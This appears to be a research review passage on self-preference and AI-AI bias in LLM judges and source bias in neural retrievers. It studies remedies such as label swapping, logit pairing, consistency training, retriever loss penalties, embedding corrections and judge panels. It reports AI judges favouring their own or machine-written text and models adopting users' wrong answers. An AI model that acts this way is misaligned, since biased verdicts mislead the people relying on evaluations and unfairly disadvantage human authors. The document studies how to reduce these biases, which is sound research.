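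DPO on the chosen and rejected verdicts will tend to correct the verdicts without removing the label effect. Its loss depends only on how far the judge has moved from the frozen reference. With $\beta = 0.5$, raising the log-odds of the correct verdict by 2 in all four versions gives an average loss of 0.313. All four verdicts are then correct, but the labels matter as much as before. To cancel their effect, training would have to raise the log-odds by 3 in versions 1 and 3 and by 1 in versions 2 and 4. The average increase is still 2, but the average loss is higher, at 0.338. This is because the DPO loss curve flattens as the log-odds rise, so an even increase always gives a lower loss than an uneven one with the same average.

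If two texts were equally good, the remaining label effect would still make this judge pick the one labeled "you" 73% of the time. Self-preference matters most in such close cases.

SFT on the same examples does better because its loss depends on the judge's actual probabilities. The even increase leaves an average SFT loss of 0.116, while the uneven increase, which removes the label effect, leaves 0.079. These calculations suggest that a developer should not rely on DPO alone, but they assume a judge that adds a content score and a label score, and a real model may behave differently.

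Logit pairing penalizes the label effect directly. Let $z$ be the judge's log-odds of voting for A. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|z(c,\ell,o) - z(c,\ell',o)|\,\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}}$ is the SFT or DPO loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the even increase leaves a gap of 2 between the two label assignments, and the uneven one leaves none. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.012 is enough to make the uneven increase the better one under DPO.

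The penalty needs no gold verdict, so it also works on pairs of equally good texts, for which no correct verdict exists. But it can't replace the verdict loss, because a judge that always answers "1" satisfies the label condition.

Consistency training also works without gold verdicts. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it to make models ignore a user's mistaken opinion. They recorded a model's answer $y$ to a plain question $x_0$, then trained the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contained the user's opinion. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss as

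$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_{x \neq x_0} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

summed over the altered prompts. For a judge, $x_0$ would be the unlabeled comparison and the other prompts its labeled copies.

Consistency training made Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, without lowering their accuracy on MMLU. A version that matched the models' internal activations instead of their answers worked about equally well. But consistency training can only teach a model to repeat what it already does, so a judge that prefers its own prose when it sees no authorship labels will learn to prefer it with labels too.

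Irpan and colleagues also tried a DPO version, which treats the answer given without the cue as preferred and the answer given with it as rejected. It worked very well on the smallest Gemma model but did worse than every other method on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge with only two possible verdicts would produce a usable pair only when the label changed its verdict, so the rejected answer would always be the verdict the label favored. Training on such pairs counteracts the label's effect, but nothing stops the correction once the effect reaches zero, so the judge could become biased against its own work.

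### How much labels alone change a verdict

Chae and colleagues found a 0.43-point label effect when ten judges scored sets of story ingredients, which is the clearest evidence that labels are worth training against. For each judge, they formed 40 pairs of one set by the judge and one by another model. The judge's earlier, unlabeled scores for the two sets differed by at most 0.25 points overall and 1 point on any criterion. The judge then scored both sets under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", three times each, for 4,800 evaluations across the ten judges. It saw one set at a time, so it never compared two labels directly.

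Under the "own" label, the judges' own sets averaged 4.92 and other models' sets 4.91 on the seven-point scale. Under the "another model" label, the averages were 4.50 and 4.48. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but they differed in how each label moved their scores from the unlabeled ones, as the table shows for six of them.

| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
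|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Because of these differences, the training set needs both the judge's own label and another model's. Labeling only the judge's own text and training toward the unlabeled verdict would address the whole effect in Claude Opus 4.7 but do nothing for GPT-5.5, which marks down text labeled as another model's.

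Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals, which Claude Haiku 4.5 had first rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Deducting a fixed bonus from a judge's scores for its own work would therefore increase the error in the feasibility scores. Training on swapped labels could in principle correct errors in both directions, because it teaches the judge to give the same work the same score under either label.

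These results apply to explicit authorship labels, which many evaluation pipelines never show. The researchers also note that they did not test tasks with checkable answers, where labels might matter less.

People also respond to authorship labels. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports an experiment in which human raters compared literary texts by a model and by a person. They chose the model's text 47.8% of the time when the labels were true and 61.5% when it was labeled "human". A judge trained on verdicts from people who can see the labels would learn this preference. The human verdicts in a training set should therefore come from raters who do not know who wrote each text.

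### Rewriting the prose

In all four versions of the bridge example, summary B still reads like the judge's own writing. Swapping labels trains the judge to ignore stated authorship but not familiar style. The AI-AI bias that Laurito and colleagues measured would probably remain after such training, because the models they tested were given no authorship labels.

To remove the influence of style, the developer has to change the style and keep the content. In the bridge example, the developer writes both the correct and the incorrect summary in each model's style. One comparison then pairs the correct summary in the judge's style with the incorrect one in the other model's style, and a second comparison swaps the styles. Presenting each comparison in both orders again gives four versions, and the correct summary is labeled as better in all of them.

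Style rewriting alone would leave the label effect in place, because a judge trained on prompts without labels never learns to ignore them. A developer who wants to remove the influence of both style and labels could combine style rewriting with label swapping, which gives eight versions of each comparison.

Rewriting a text is riskier than swapping its authorship label, because rewriting can accidentally change the text's quality. Zhou and colleagues give an example from their work on other biases. A user had written "I want to argue with you", and the better of two replies offered a civil debate. The researchers had a model produce a worse reply with attractive formatting, but it wrote a useful, well-organized guide to debating that was better than the offer of a debate. Training on that pair with the original preference label would have taught the judge to prefer the worse reply.

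Automated checks catch only some of these errors. *Truth or Twist* (2025) examined texts that models had rewritten to change the correct label, for instance by turning a positive review into a negative one. Even the best model at checking whether the label had changed differed from human participants by 22.78% on average. The paper concludes that generating data this way still needs human oversight.

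It is also hard to know when a rewrite has removed every trace of the author. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* reports that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that the bias returned when the researchers matched the two texts' styles more completely. The choice of content can also reveal an author. In the study by Chae and colleagues, the models only selected ready-made sentences, but a simple classifier identified which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The judges did not favor their own selections when the selections were unlabeled, so a recognizable pattern need not produce a bias. But if such a pattern did produce one, training that varies only the style would not remove it.

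### Training judges to ignore other cues

The closest training experiment, by Zhou and colleagues, covers 12 biases but not self-preference. The biases concern length, citations, formatting, confidence, flattery, emotional tone, specific detail, apparent second thoughts, majority opinion, position, gender and race.

They built their training data from existing pairs of better and worse answers.

1. For most biases, GPT-4o wrote an additional wrong answer that displayed the irrelevant feature, such as a false claim with an impressive citation. For majority opinion, apparent second thoughts and position, the researchers changed the prompt or the order of the answers instead.
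2. GPT-4o then checked that the original better answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of examples that failed.
3. To see whether GPT-4o was too lenient toward its own work, they repeated the check with a Qwen model, which agreed with it 83.7% of the time.
4. Two human experts reviewed 100 of the remaining examples. They found the intended feature in 87% and the original quality order intact in 96%.

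Training began with a short SFT stage, using 100 examples of each bias with GPT-4o's written reasoning. The second stage used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the judge writes several verdicts on the same comparison, four in this case, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. A correct verdict earned 1, a wrong one 0, and a badly formatted response lost 0.5. If three well-formatted verdicts are right and one is wrong, the average is 0.75, so the wrong verdict falls 0.75 below it. If all four are right, their rewards are equal and the comparison provides no training signal.

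The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of correct verdicts that become wrong when the researchers add the irrelevant feature. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

| Training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, feature added | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| SFT only | 72.8 | 60.8 | 26.4 |
| GRPO only | 71.7 | 76.5 | 12.7 |
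| SFT and GRPO, ordinary pairs | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| SFT and GRPO, with bias examples | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |

The full method cut the bias sensitivity rate by more than half. The resulting model also scored higher than the untrained model on four general judging tests, though slightly lower than a model trained the same way on ordinary pairs. Adding more bias examples did not help. With as many of them as ordinary pairs, the rate was 11.9% and agreement on one general test fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

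But the judge may have learned to penalize these features rather than ignore them. After training, it was right 77.4% of the time with the feature added and 72.1% without it. A judge that ignored the feature should score about the same in both cases. In most of the training examples, the answer with the added feature was the wrong one, so a judge could improve by treating citations or confident language as signs of a bad answer. The test also put the feature on the worse answer for most of the biases, and the bias sensitivity rate doesn't measure whether the judge now rejects good answers that have it.

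In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on two-choice exam questions with an added claim about what most people choose. When the claim always supported the wrong answer in training, the model kept its original choice under misleading claims 84.2% of the time, up from 63.6%. But under correct claims the rate fell from 90.4% to 71.2%, because the model had learned to oppose the majority. When the claim was right in half of the training examples, the rate was 80.0% under misleading claims and 89.7% under correct ones. A swapped-authorship pair has the same balance, since each label appears once on the better text and once on the worse one.

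The reward must also be balanced. Besides 1 point for a correct answer, Wang and colleagues give a bonus $\gamma_1$ for resisting a misleading claim, a penalty $\gamma_1$ for following one, and a penalty $\gamma_2$ for rejecting a correct one. A model that doesn't know the answer receives $(1-\gamma_1)/2$ on average by following the claim and $(1+\gamma_1-\gamma_2)/2$ by opposing it. Opposing it yields more reward unless $\gamma_2$ is at least twice $\gamma_1$. With authorship labels, a similar reward could teach an uncertain judge to vote against its own work. Rewarding only correct verdicts on all four versions avoids this.

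Wang and colleagues also tested cues that were absent from training, which Zhou and colleagues did not. After training on majority claims alone, Qwen3-4B kept its choice more often when a misleading cue cited an authority (72.9%, up from 68.5%) or added irrelevant information (79.7%, up from 40.6%). The larger gain is less certain than it looks, because the untrained model's scores for irrelevant information are almost identical in the validation and test results, even though the questions were different. Training did not reduce position bias. When the correct answer came second, the share of stable choices fell from 38.6% to 36.4%. Authorship labels, like majority claims, are statements in the prompt, so training on one might carry over to the other. Familiar prose style is a different kind of cue, and these results do not suggest that training would affect it.

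The same experiments give a reason for caution about SFT. After SFT on majority claims, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's score on questions without a cue fell from 84.3% to 52.1%, while the 4B model improved. In a sample of responses from SFT-trained models, 89% contained phrases about thinking independently, but only 12% used relevant subject knowledge. SFT on swapped labels might similarly train a judge that writes out its reasoning to claim impartiality without examining the texts carefully.

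Some existing judges have had related training. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) lists JudgeLM, which learned from GPT-4's verdicts on 100,000 tasks with the answers shown in swapped order. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, changing the order still overturned 31.5% of the verdicts that JudgeLM's 7-billion-parameter version had got right. Its original accuracy was only 51.6%, so some of those reversals may reflect guesswork, but training on swapped copies did not guarantee a stable judge. *FairJudge* comes closer to varying authorship because its training data vary the teacher model, but it does not test for self-preference.

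Researchers could easily test this directly by training one copy of a judge on all four versions of each comparison and another on the same comparisons without labels. Both copies would then judge new texts with true labels, false labels and no labels. If swapping labels works as intended, the copy trained on all four versions should give the same verdicts under true and false labels, even when the labels use unfamiliar wording such as "written by your team". Its verdicts on the unlabeled texts would show whether its preference for its own prose had also changed.

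## Training search systems not to favor machine-written text

Researchers have trained search systems on pairs of passages with the same content, one written by a person and one by a model. Search systems don't write text themselves, so these experiments concern favoritism toward machine-written text in general rather than self-preference.

A retriever finds the passages in a large collection that are most relevant to a query. Older retrievers, such as BM25, compare the words in the query with those in each passage. A dense retriever uses a neural network, often a small language model such as BERT, to convert the query $q$ and each passage $d$ into embeddings $h(q)$ and $h(d)$. The relevance score is their dot product, $s(q,d) = \langle h(q), h(d)\rangle$. In training, the network sees a query, a passage $d^+$ that annotators marked as relevant, and other passages $d^-$, called negatives.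 The usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,d^+)} + \sum_{d^-} e^{s(q,d^-)}},$$

which falls as the relevant passage's score rises above those of the negatives.

### Source bias

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "source bias" for retrievers' tendency to rank machine-written passages above equivalent human ones. They had Llama 2 rewrite every passage in SciFact, a set of scientific abstracts, and NQ320K, a set of Wikipedia passages. Each rewrite kept the original's relevance label, and the retrievers searched both versions together. Annotators who did not know which version was machine-written compared 50 pairs from each collection. They judged the two versions equally relevant in 100% of the SciFact pairs and 98% of the NQ320K pairs, and equally well written in 86% and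 90%.

To measure the bias, Dai and colleagues scored each ranking twice with NDCG, a standard measure that gives more credit for relevant passages near the top. They counted only human passages as relevant the first time ($H$) and only machine passages the second time ($M$), and then computed

$$\text{Relative } \Delta = \frac{H - M}{\frac{1}{2}(H + M)} \times 100\%.$$

A negative Relative Δ means that machine text ranks higher than human text. For example, the retriever ANCE put a relevant human passage first for 15.3% of SciFact queries and a relevant machine passage first for 24.7%, a Relative Δ of −47.0%.

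All four dense retrievers favored machine text on both collections, with Relative Δ between −7.1% and −51.8% for the top result. BM25, a word-matching system, favored human text. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) attributes such systems' preferences to how closely a passage's vocabulary matches the query's, and people had written these queries. The strongest bias appeared in monoT5, a re-ranker that reads the query and a passage together and reorders another system's results. After it reordered BM25's results on SciFact, Relative Δ went from +23.9% to −67.3%.

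### Which training creates the preference

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, noticed that developers had fine-tuned all four those dense retrievers on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages marked as relevant. They therefore started with four retrievers that had not learned from human relevance labels: E5, Contriever and two versions of AugTriever. They compared these with copies fine-tuned on MS MARCO, on human passages from the test collection, or on Llama 2's rewrites of those passages. The table gives Relative Δ for the top result, in percent.

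| Retriever | No fine-tuning | MS MARCO | Human passages | Machine passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tested on SciFact* | | | | |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| AugTriever (TQGen+) | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
| AugTriever (All) | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
| *Tested on NQ320K* | | | | |
| E5 | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| Contriever | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
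| AugTriever (TQGen+) | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever (All) | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

Before fine-tuning, half of the eight results favored human text, so source bias is not built into dense retrievers. After fine-tuning on MS MARCO, seven of the eight favored machine text. Three of the eight results shifted toward human text, from an extreme preference for machine text to a weaker one or a slight preference for human text, although Xion and Nejdl describe a consistent shift toward machine text.

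Fine-tuning on MS MARCO also made three of the models worse at retrieval. The second AugTriever model ranked a relevant passage, human- or machine-written, first for 47.4% of SciFact queries before fine-tuning and for only 9.3% afterwards. E5 and the other AugTriever model got worse on both collections. Contriever, for which Xion and Nejdl used a published MS MARCO version instead of training their own, improved on both. Its change from favoring human text to favoring machine text is therefore the most convincing result in that column.

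Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about MS MARCO in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. They fine-tuned three retrievers on MS MARCO and tested each on 14 datasets. Machine text had the advantage in 16 of the 42 retriever-dataset combinations before fine-tuning and in 38 afterwards. Here too, a minority of results (eight) moved toward human text, and in all eight the retriever had favored machine text before fine-tuning. Training on MS MARCO seems to leave retrievers with a moderate preference for machine text almost regardless of where they started.

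The last two columns of the table give the cleanest comparison, because they share the same queries and relevance labels and differ only in the wording of the passages. Replacing human passages with machine ones moved all eight results toward machine text, by 49 points on average. Some of that shift may reflect familiarity with particular passages rather than with machine style, since the training and test queries draw on the same collections.

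If the negatives also came from the rewritten collection, as is common, no training example ranked a machine passage above a human one. A retriever could then come to prefer machine text just by learning to match queries to machine prose. But fine-tuning on human text did not reliably produce a preference for human text. All four retrievers favored human text after training on NQ320K, but three of the four favored machine text after training on SciFact.

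### Perplexity and other features of style

In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that retrievers favor machine text because it has lower perplexity, meaning that it is more predictable to a language model. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several levels of sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Lower temperatures produced more predictable passages, and the retriever ANCE gave these higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three datasets.

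They then estimated the effect of perplexity by two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a passage's perplexity from its source, human or machine, and the second predicts its relevance score from that predicted perplexity. With only two sources, the estimate is essentially

$$c = \frac{\text{average machine score} - \text{average human score}}{\text{average machine perplexity} - \text{average human perplexity}}.$$

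The estimate was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. But the method assumes that source affects the score only through perplexity. If retrievers responded to vocabulary or sentence structure, the formula would still attribute the whole difference to perplexity.

Xion and Nejdl tested the explanation by measuring how predictable each passage was to the retriever. They attached BERT's word-predicting output layer to each retriever's network and computed the perplexity of both versions of each relevant passage. If perplexity determined the ranking, the version with lower perplexity should usually get the higher relevance score, but it did so only about half the time or less. On SciFact, the rate was 42.2% for Contriever and 46.1% for Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, even though the fine-tuned model favored machine text. This counts against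 perplexity as the main cause, but the test may be unreliable because fine-tuning can change a network so much that the old output layer no longer fits it.

Huang and colleagues offer a broader explanation, in which perplexity is one of several surface features that relevance labels teach a retriever to reward. In MS MARCO, passages marked as relevant have lower perplexity and slightly more distinctive words than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. The ranking loss rewards any feature that separates relevant passages from negatives, because the score that minimizes it is, apart from an amount that is the same for every passage,

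$$\log\frac{R_q(d)}{N_q(d)}.$$

Here $R_q(d)$ is the probability of drawing $d$ as a relevant passage for the query $q$, and $N_q(d)$ is the probability of drawing it as a negative. Suppose 40% of relevant passages and 20% of negatives are polished, whatever their topic. Being polished then adds $\log(0.4/0.2) \approx 0.69$ to a passage's score, and being unpolished subtracts $0.29$. A machine rewrite that polishes an unpolished passage therefore raises its score by about one point without making it more relevant.

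*Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) reports a similar side effect of relevance labels. Passages that annotators had marked as relevant tended to be self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, and trained retrievers ranked such passages higher even when other passages were just as relevant. In the data from Huang and colleagues, perplexity by itself correlated only very weakly with the relevance score, between −0.033 and −0.021 across 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages.

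### A penalty in the loss

Dai and colleagues proposed training retrievers directly against source bias. Each training example contains a query $q$, a relevant human passage $d^H$ and a machine rewrite $d^G$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \alpha \sum \max\{0,\; s(q,d^G) - s(q,d^H)\}.$$

The second term is zero when the human passage scores at least as high as the rewrite, and otherwise grows with the gap. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of this penalty. Dai and colleagues trained ANCE and another retriever, BERM, with values of $\alpha$ from 0.0001 to 0.01. As $\alpha$ increased, both retrievers shifted from favoring machine text to favoring human text. Ranking quality on the original human-written SciFact collection stayed about the same for ANCE and improved for BERM, perhaps because the rewrites served as additional training data.

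The penalty overshoots because it applies only when the machine version scores higher. If a retriever's scores for the machine version exceed those for the human version by 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 on four queries, it has no bias on average, but the penalty is 0.4. Reducing the two positive gaps to zero eliminates the penalty and leaves an average advantage of 0.1 for human text. Penalizing the absolute difference, as logit pairing does with identity labels, would instead push all four gaps toward zero.

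### Corrections after training

Wang, Dai and colleagues use pairs of human and machine passages to correct a trained retriever's scores without changing its weights. They estimate $c$ from 128 pairs and replace each score with $s(q,d) - c\,P(d)$, where $P(d)$ is the passage's perplexity. Because $c$ is negative, less predictable passages gain more. The table shows Relative Δ, in percent, for the top three results before and after the correction. The pairs came from the training data for DL19, a set of general web queries. TREC-COVID contains medical queries, and SCIDOCS contains scientific papers.

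| Retriever | DL19 | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −23.7 → +5.9 | −39.6 → −18.4 | −2.9 → +29.2 |
| ANCE | −21.0 → +35.0 | −33.6 → −1.9 | −1.6 → +26.3 |
| TAS-B | −49.2 → −10.0 | −73.4 → −37.4 | −1.9 → +23.5 |
| Contriever | −21.9 → −5.3 | −62.3 → −31.3 | −7.0 → +1.6 |

The correction left a strong bias toward machine text on TREC-COVID, and on SCIDOCS it gave three nearly neutral retrievers a strong bias toward human text. A single constant per retriever can't fit collections whose original biases differ so much. Ranking quality, measured by NDCG, changed by less than two points in 17 of 18 tests. In the other test, BERT on TREC-COVID, it fell from 53.7 to 45.9.

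Huang and colleagues tried a correction that does not depend on perplexity. They took 1,100 pairs from datasets other than the one they were testing, subtracted the human passage's embedding from the machine passage's, and averaged the differences. With $n$ as this average scaled to length 1, they replaced every passage embedding $v$ with

$$v' = v - \langle v, n\rangle\, n,$$

which removes the part of the embedding that points in the direction of machine text. On average over five datasets, the remaining bias ranged from 10% of its original size for ANCE to 67% for a retriever called DRAGON. The correction also reduced bias in 23 of 25 tests on passages by a newer model, Qwen3-32B. The risk is that it discards useful information. Huang and colleagues found that the direction from human to machine text partly coincides with the direction from irrelevant to relevant passages.

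They also reduced the bias during training without using any machine text, by choosing different negatives. When the negatives were passages marked relevant to other queries, both sides of each comparison had the polish typical of relevant passages, so polish no longer helped the retriever tell them apart. On a scale from −1 (all top results machine-written) to +1 (all human-written), the average preference was −0.023 with these negatives and −0.109 with passages from the wider collection that looked relevant but had no relevance label. The fairer retriever also ranked passages less accurately, because it had not trained on those relevant-looking passages, which teach a retriever to make fine distinctions.

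Another approach is to train the model that writes the passages, as in *Mitigating Source Bias with LLM Alignment* (2025), which Huang and colleagues cite. A developer could use DPO, for example, and mark the rewrite that the retriever scores closest to the human original as preferred. This leaves the retriever's ranking of existing passages unchanged, but it only helps with text from models trained this way. A seller who benefits from a high ranking would have no reason to use such a model.

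### From retrievers to models that choose

Paired passages would also be useful for training a language model that chooses between offers. Laurito and colleagues compared human and machine descriptions of the same products, and a developer could add a penalty on such pairs to the judge's usual training loss. The penalty should pull the model toward the human rate of choosing machine text, not toward 50%. With $p$ as the human rate, a suitable loss would be

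$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[P(\text{machine version wins})] - p\,\big|,$$

with the average taken over many pairs and both orders. Applying the penalty to the average rather than to each pair leaves the model free to choose the better text in individual cases. Nobody appears to have tested this on a judge.

The retrieval results also suggest that a judge's training set should contain human-written text. Retrievers trained on machine-written passages came to favor machine text, so a judge trained only on comparisons between model-written answers may develop the same bias, even though human text never loses in those comparisons.

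Other parts of the problem don't arise in retrieval. A dense retriever doesn't write passages, so it can't favor its own, and it scores each passage separately, so it can't favor whichever comes first. Its input contains no identity labels, and it gains or loses nothing by ranking one passage above another. Removing source bias from a retriever therefore provides no evidence about how an agent would treat a counterpart labeled as an AI, or whether it would still be fair when it could benefit from favoritism.

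## Prompting, ensembles and other methods that need no retraining

Developers who use another company's model as a judge often can't change its weights or add steering vectors. They can reword the judging prompt, alter the texts before the judge reads them, or add more judges. These remedies are quick to try, but most make each verdict more expensive, whereas a developer pays for training once. Deleting identity labels costs almost nothing and removes the label effect that Chae and colleagues measured. The other remedies address the bias that remains without labels.

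### An instruction and a majority vote in hiring

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested two remedies on 2,245 résumés that job seekers in 24 occupations had written before chatbots became common. They removed the short summary at the top of each résumé and had nine models write new summaries from the rest. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one, in random order and without labels, and picked the stronger one.

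Bias here is the share of pairs in which the model picks its own summary, minus the share in which it picks the human-written one. A bias of 82% means the model picks its own summary in 91% of pairs.

Since the models may simply write better summaries, Xu and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression. It predicts each choice from authorship and from measured features of the text, such as length, tone, types of words and overlap with the rest of the résumé. If $\beta$ is the coefficient on authorship, the adjusted bias is

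$$\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{e^{\beta}+1}.$$

For GPT-4o, $\beta$ is 2.305, which gives an adjusted bias of 82%. The adjusted bias was 79% for Llama 3.3 70B and 72% for DeepSeek-V3, but only 12% for Llama 3.2 3B and about −1% for Llama 3.2 1B.

These controls can't capture everything that makes a summary good. The human summaries ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, while the prompt asked the models for 30 to 80, so many pairs differed in more than style. Xu and colleagues also hired 18 people to compare summaries, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own even where people preferred the human one. When the models polished the human summary instead of writing a new one, the regression coefficients imply a bias of 49% for GPT-4o, 69% for Llama and 64% for DeepSeek.

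Xu and colleagues call this self-preference and attribute it to self-recognition. But the adjusted bias was much smaller when the other summary came from another model instead of a human. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12% and over Llama's by 15.5%, and GPT-4o favored DeepSeek's over its own by 18%. Much of the bias against human summaries is therefore probably AI-AI bias.

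The first remedy was to instruct the judge to look only at the quality of each résumé's content, and not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written it. The second was a majority vote among the judge and two other models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the adjusted bias against human summaries.

| Judge | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
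| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The instruction worked well for Llama but left most of the bias in the other two judges. Voting worked better for all three, though a judge with a bias of 23% still picks the model's summary about 61% of the time.

### What voting can cancel

Most of the improvement from voting could have come from adding noise. Suppose the main judge picks the model-written summary with probability $p$, and the other two voters toss coins. The judge's choice wins unless both coins go against it, which happens a quarter of the time, so the majority picks the model-written summary with probability

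$$0.75p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.$$

With $p = 0.91$ this is 0.705, a bias of 41%. Two coins halve the bias of any judge, which would take the three judges from 82%, 79% and 72% to about 41%, 40% and 36%. The real panels reached 30%, 23% and 29%, so the small models seem to have done somewhat more than toss coins, perhaps by leaning slightly toward the human summaries. (The comparison is rough, because the published figures are regression estimates rather than simple frequencies.)

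Adding two members that guess at random also halves a judge's advantage over chance. A judge that picks the better of two texts 80% of the time would be right only 65% of the time in a majority vote with them. Xu and colleagues chose the two small models because they showed little bias toward their own summaries, but a model that can't tell summaries apart would show little bias too. The regression explained almost none of the 1B model's choices, as expected if it was guessing. The paper doesn't report whether the panels still picked the better summaries, so an employer can't tell how much accuracy was lost for the apparent gain in fairness.

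Voting has a stronger justification when competent judges have different biases. Suppose models A, B and C judge two equally good answers, one by A and one by B. A picks its own answer 80% of the time, B picks its own 80% of the time, and C is neutral. If they vote independently, A's answer gets at least two votes with probability

$$\underbrace{0.08}_{\text{A, B and C}} + \underbrace{0.08}_{\text{A and B}} + \underbrace{0.32}_{\text{A and C}} + \underbrace{0.02}_{\text{B and C}} = 0.5.$$

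The two biases cancel. But suppose the same three models compare a machine-written text with an equally good human one, and each picks the machine text 80% of the time. The majority then picks it with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

Majority voting can strengthen a bias that the judges share. If five judges each made the biased choice 80% of the time and voted independently, the majority would make it 94% of the time. If the judges always voted alike, the rate would stay at 80%. Each of the five models that Laurito and colleagues tested chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, so a majority vote among them would choose those descriptions at least 92% of the time if their votes were independent.

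The hiring panels therefore helped because their extra members did not share the main judge's preference for its own summaries. If GPT-4o had instead voted with two large models that also picked its summaries 91% of the time, and all three had judged independently, the panel would have picked them in about 98% of pairs.

Some models do have opposing biases that a vote could cancel. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that GLM-4-Flash rated its own answers 90% higher than the other judges did, while GPT-4o rated its own 38% lower. When Pombal and colleagues combined the largest judge from each of five families in a majority vote on IFEval, self-preference fell but did not disappear, and accuracy did not suffer. Including good judges contributed more to this result than using different families did, which is a reason not to fill a panel with weak models.

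Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. If every pair of judges has the same error correlation $\rho$, averaging $n$ verdicts is worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges carried about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent ones, and that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. In the formula, a correlation of 0.39 is enough to reduce nine votes to 2.2. For juries made up only of Qwen3 judges, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so even a very large jury would be worth barely more than one vote. Mixing model families did not by itself make the errors independent.

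Model judges also share tastes that are weaker in people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of how wordy a text was correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Voting can reduce a shared taste only if the voters include people, or models that lack it.

A small panel of judges may give most of the benefit. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared panels of different sizes on ratings of sentiment and toxicity. Adding a second judge reduced bias the most, and each further judge reduced it by less.

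### Judging by separate dimensions

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by having the judge compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before choosing an overall winner. Otherwise, a judge that favors the style of its own answer might choose the winner on style alone.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on four judges with a strong positive bias, using their measure for equally good answers, and report an average reduction of 31.5%. Much of this comes from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.092. If 31.5% is the mean of the four reductions, the bias of the other three judges fell by only about 19% on average. Yang and colleagues say that the judges still recognized clearly better answers about as often as before, but give no figures for this. They did not test the method on judges that undervalue their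 own work, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

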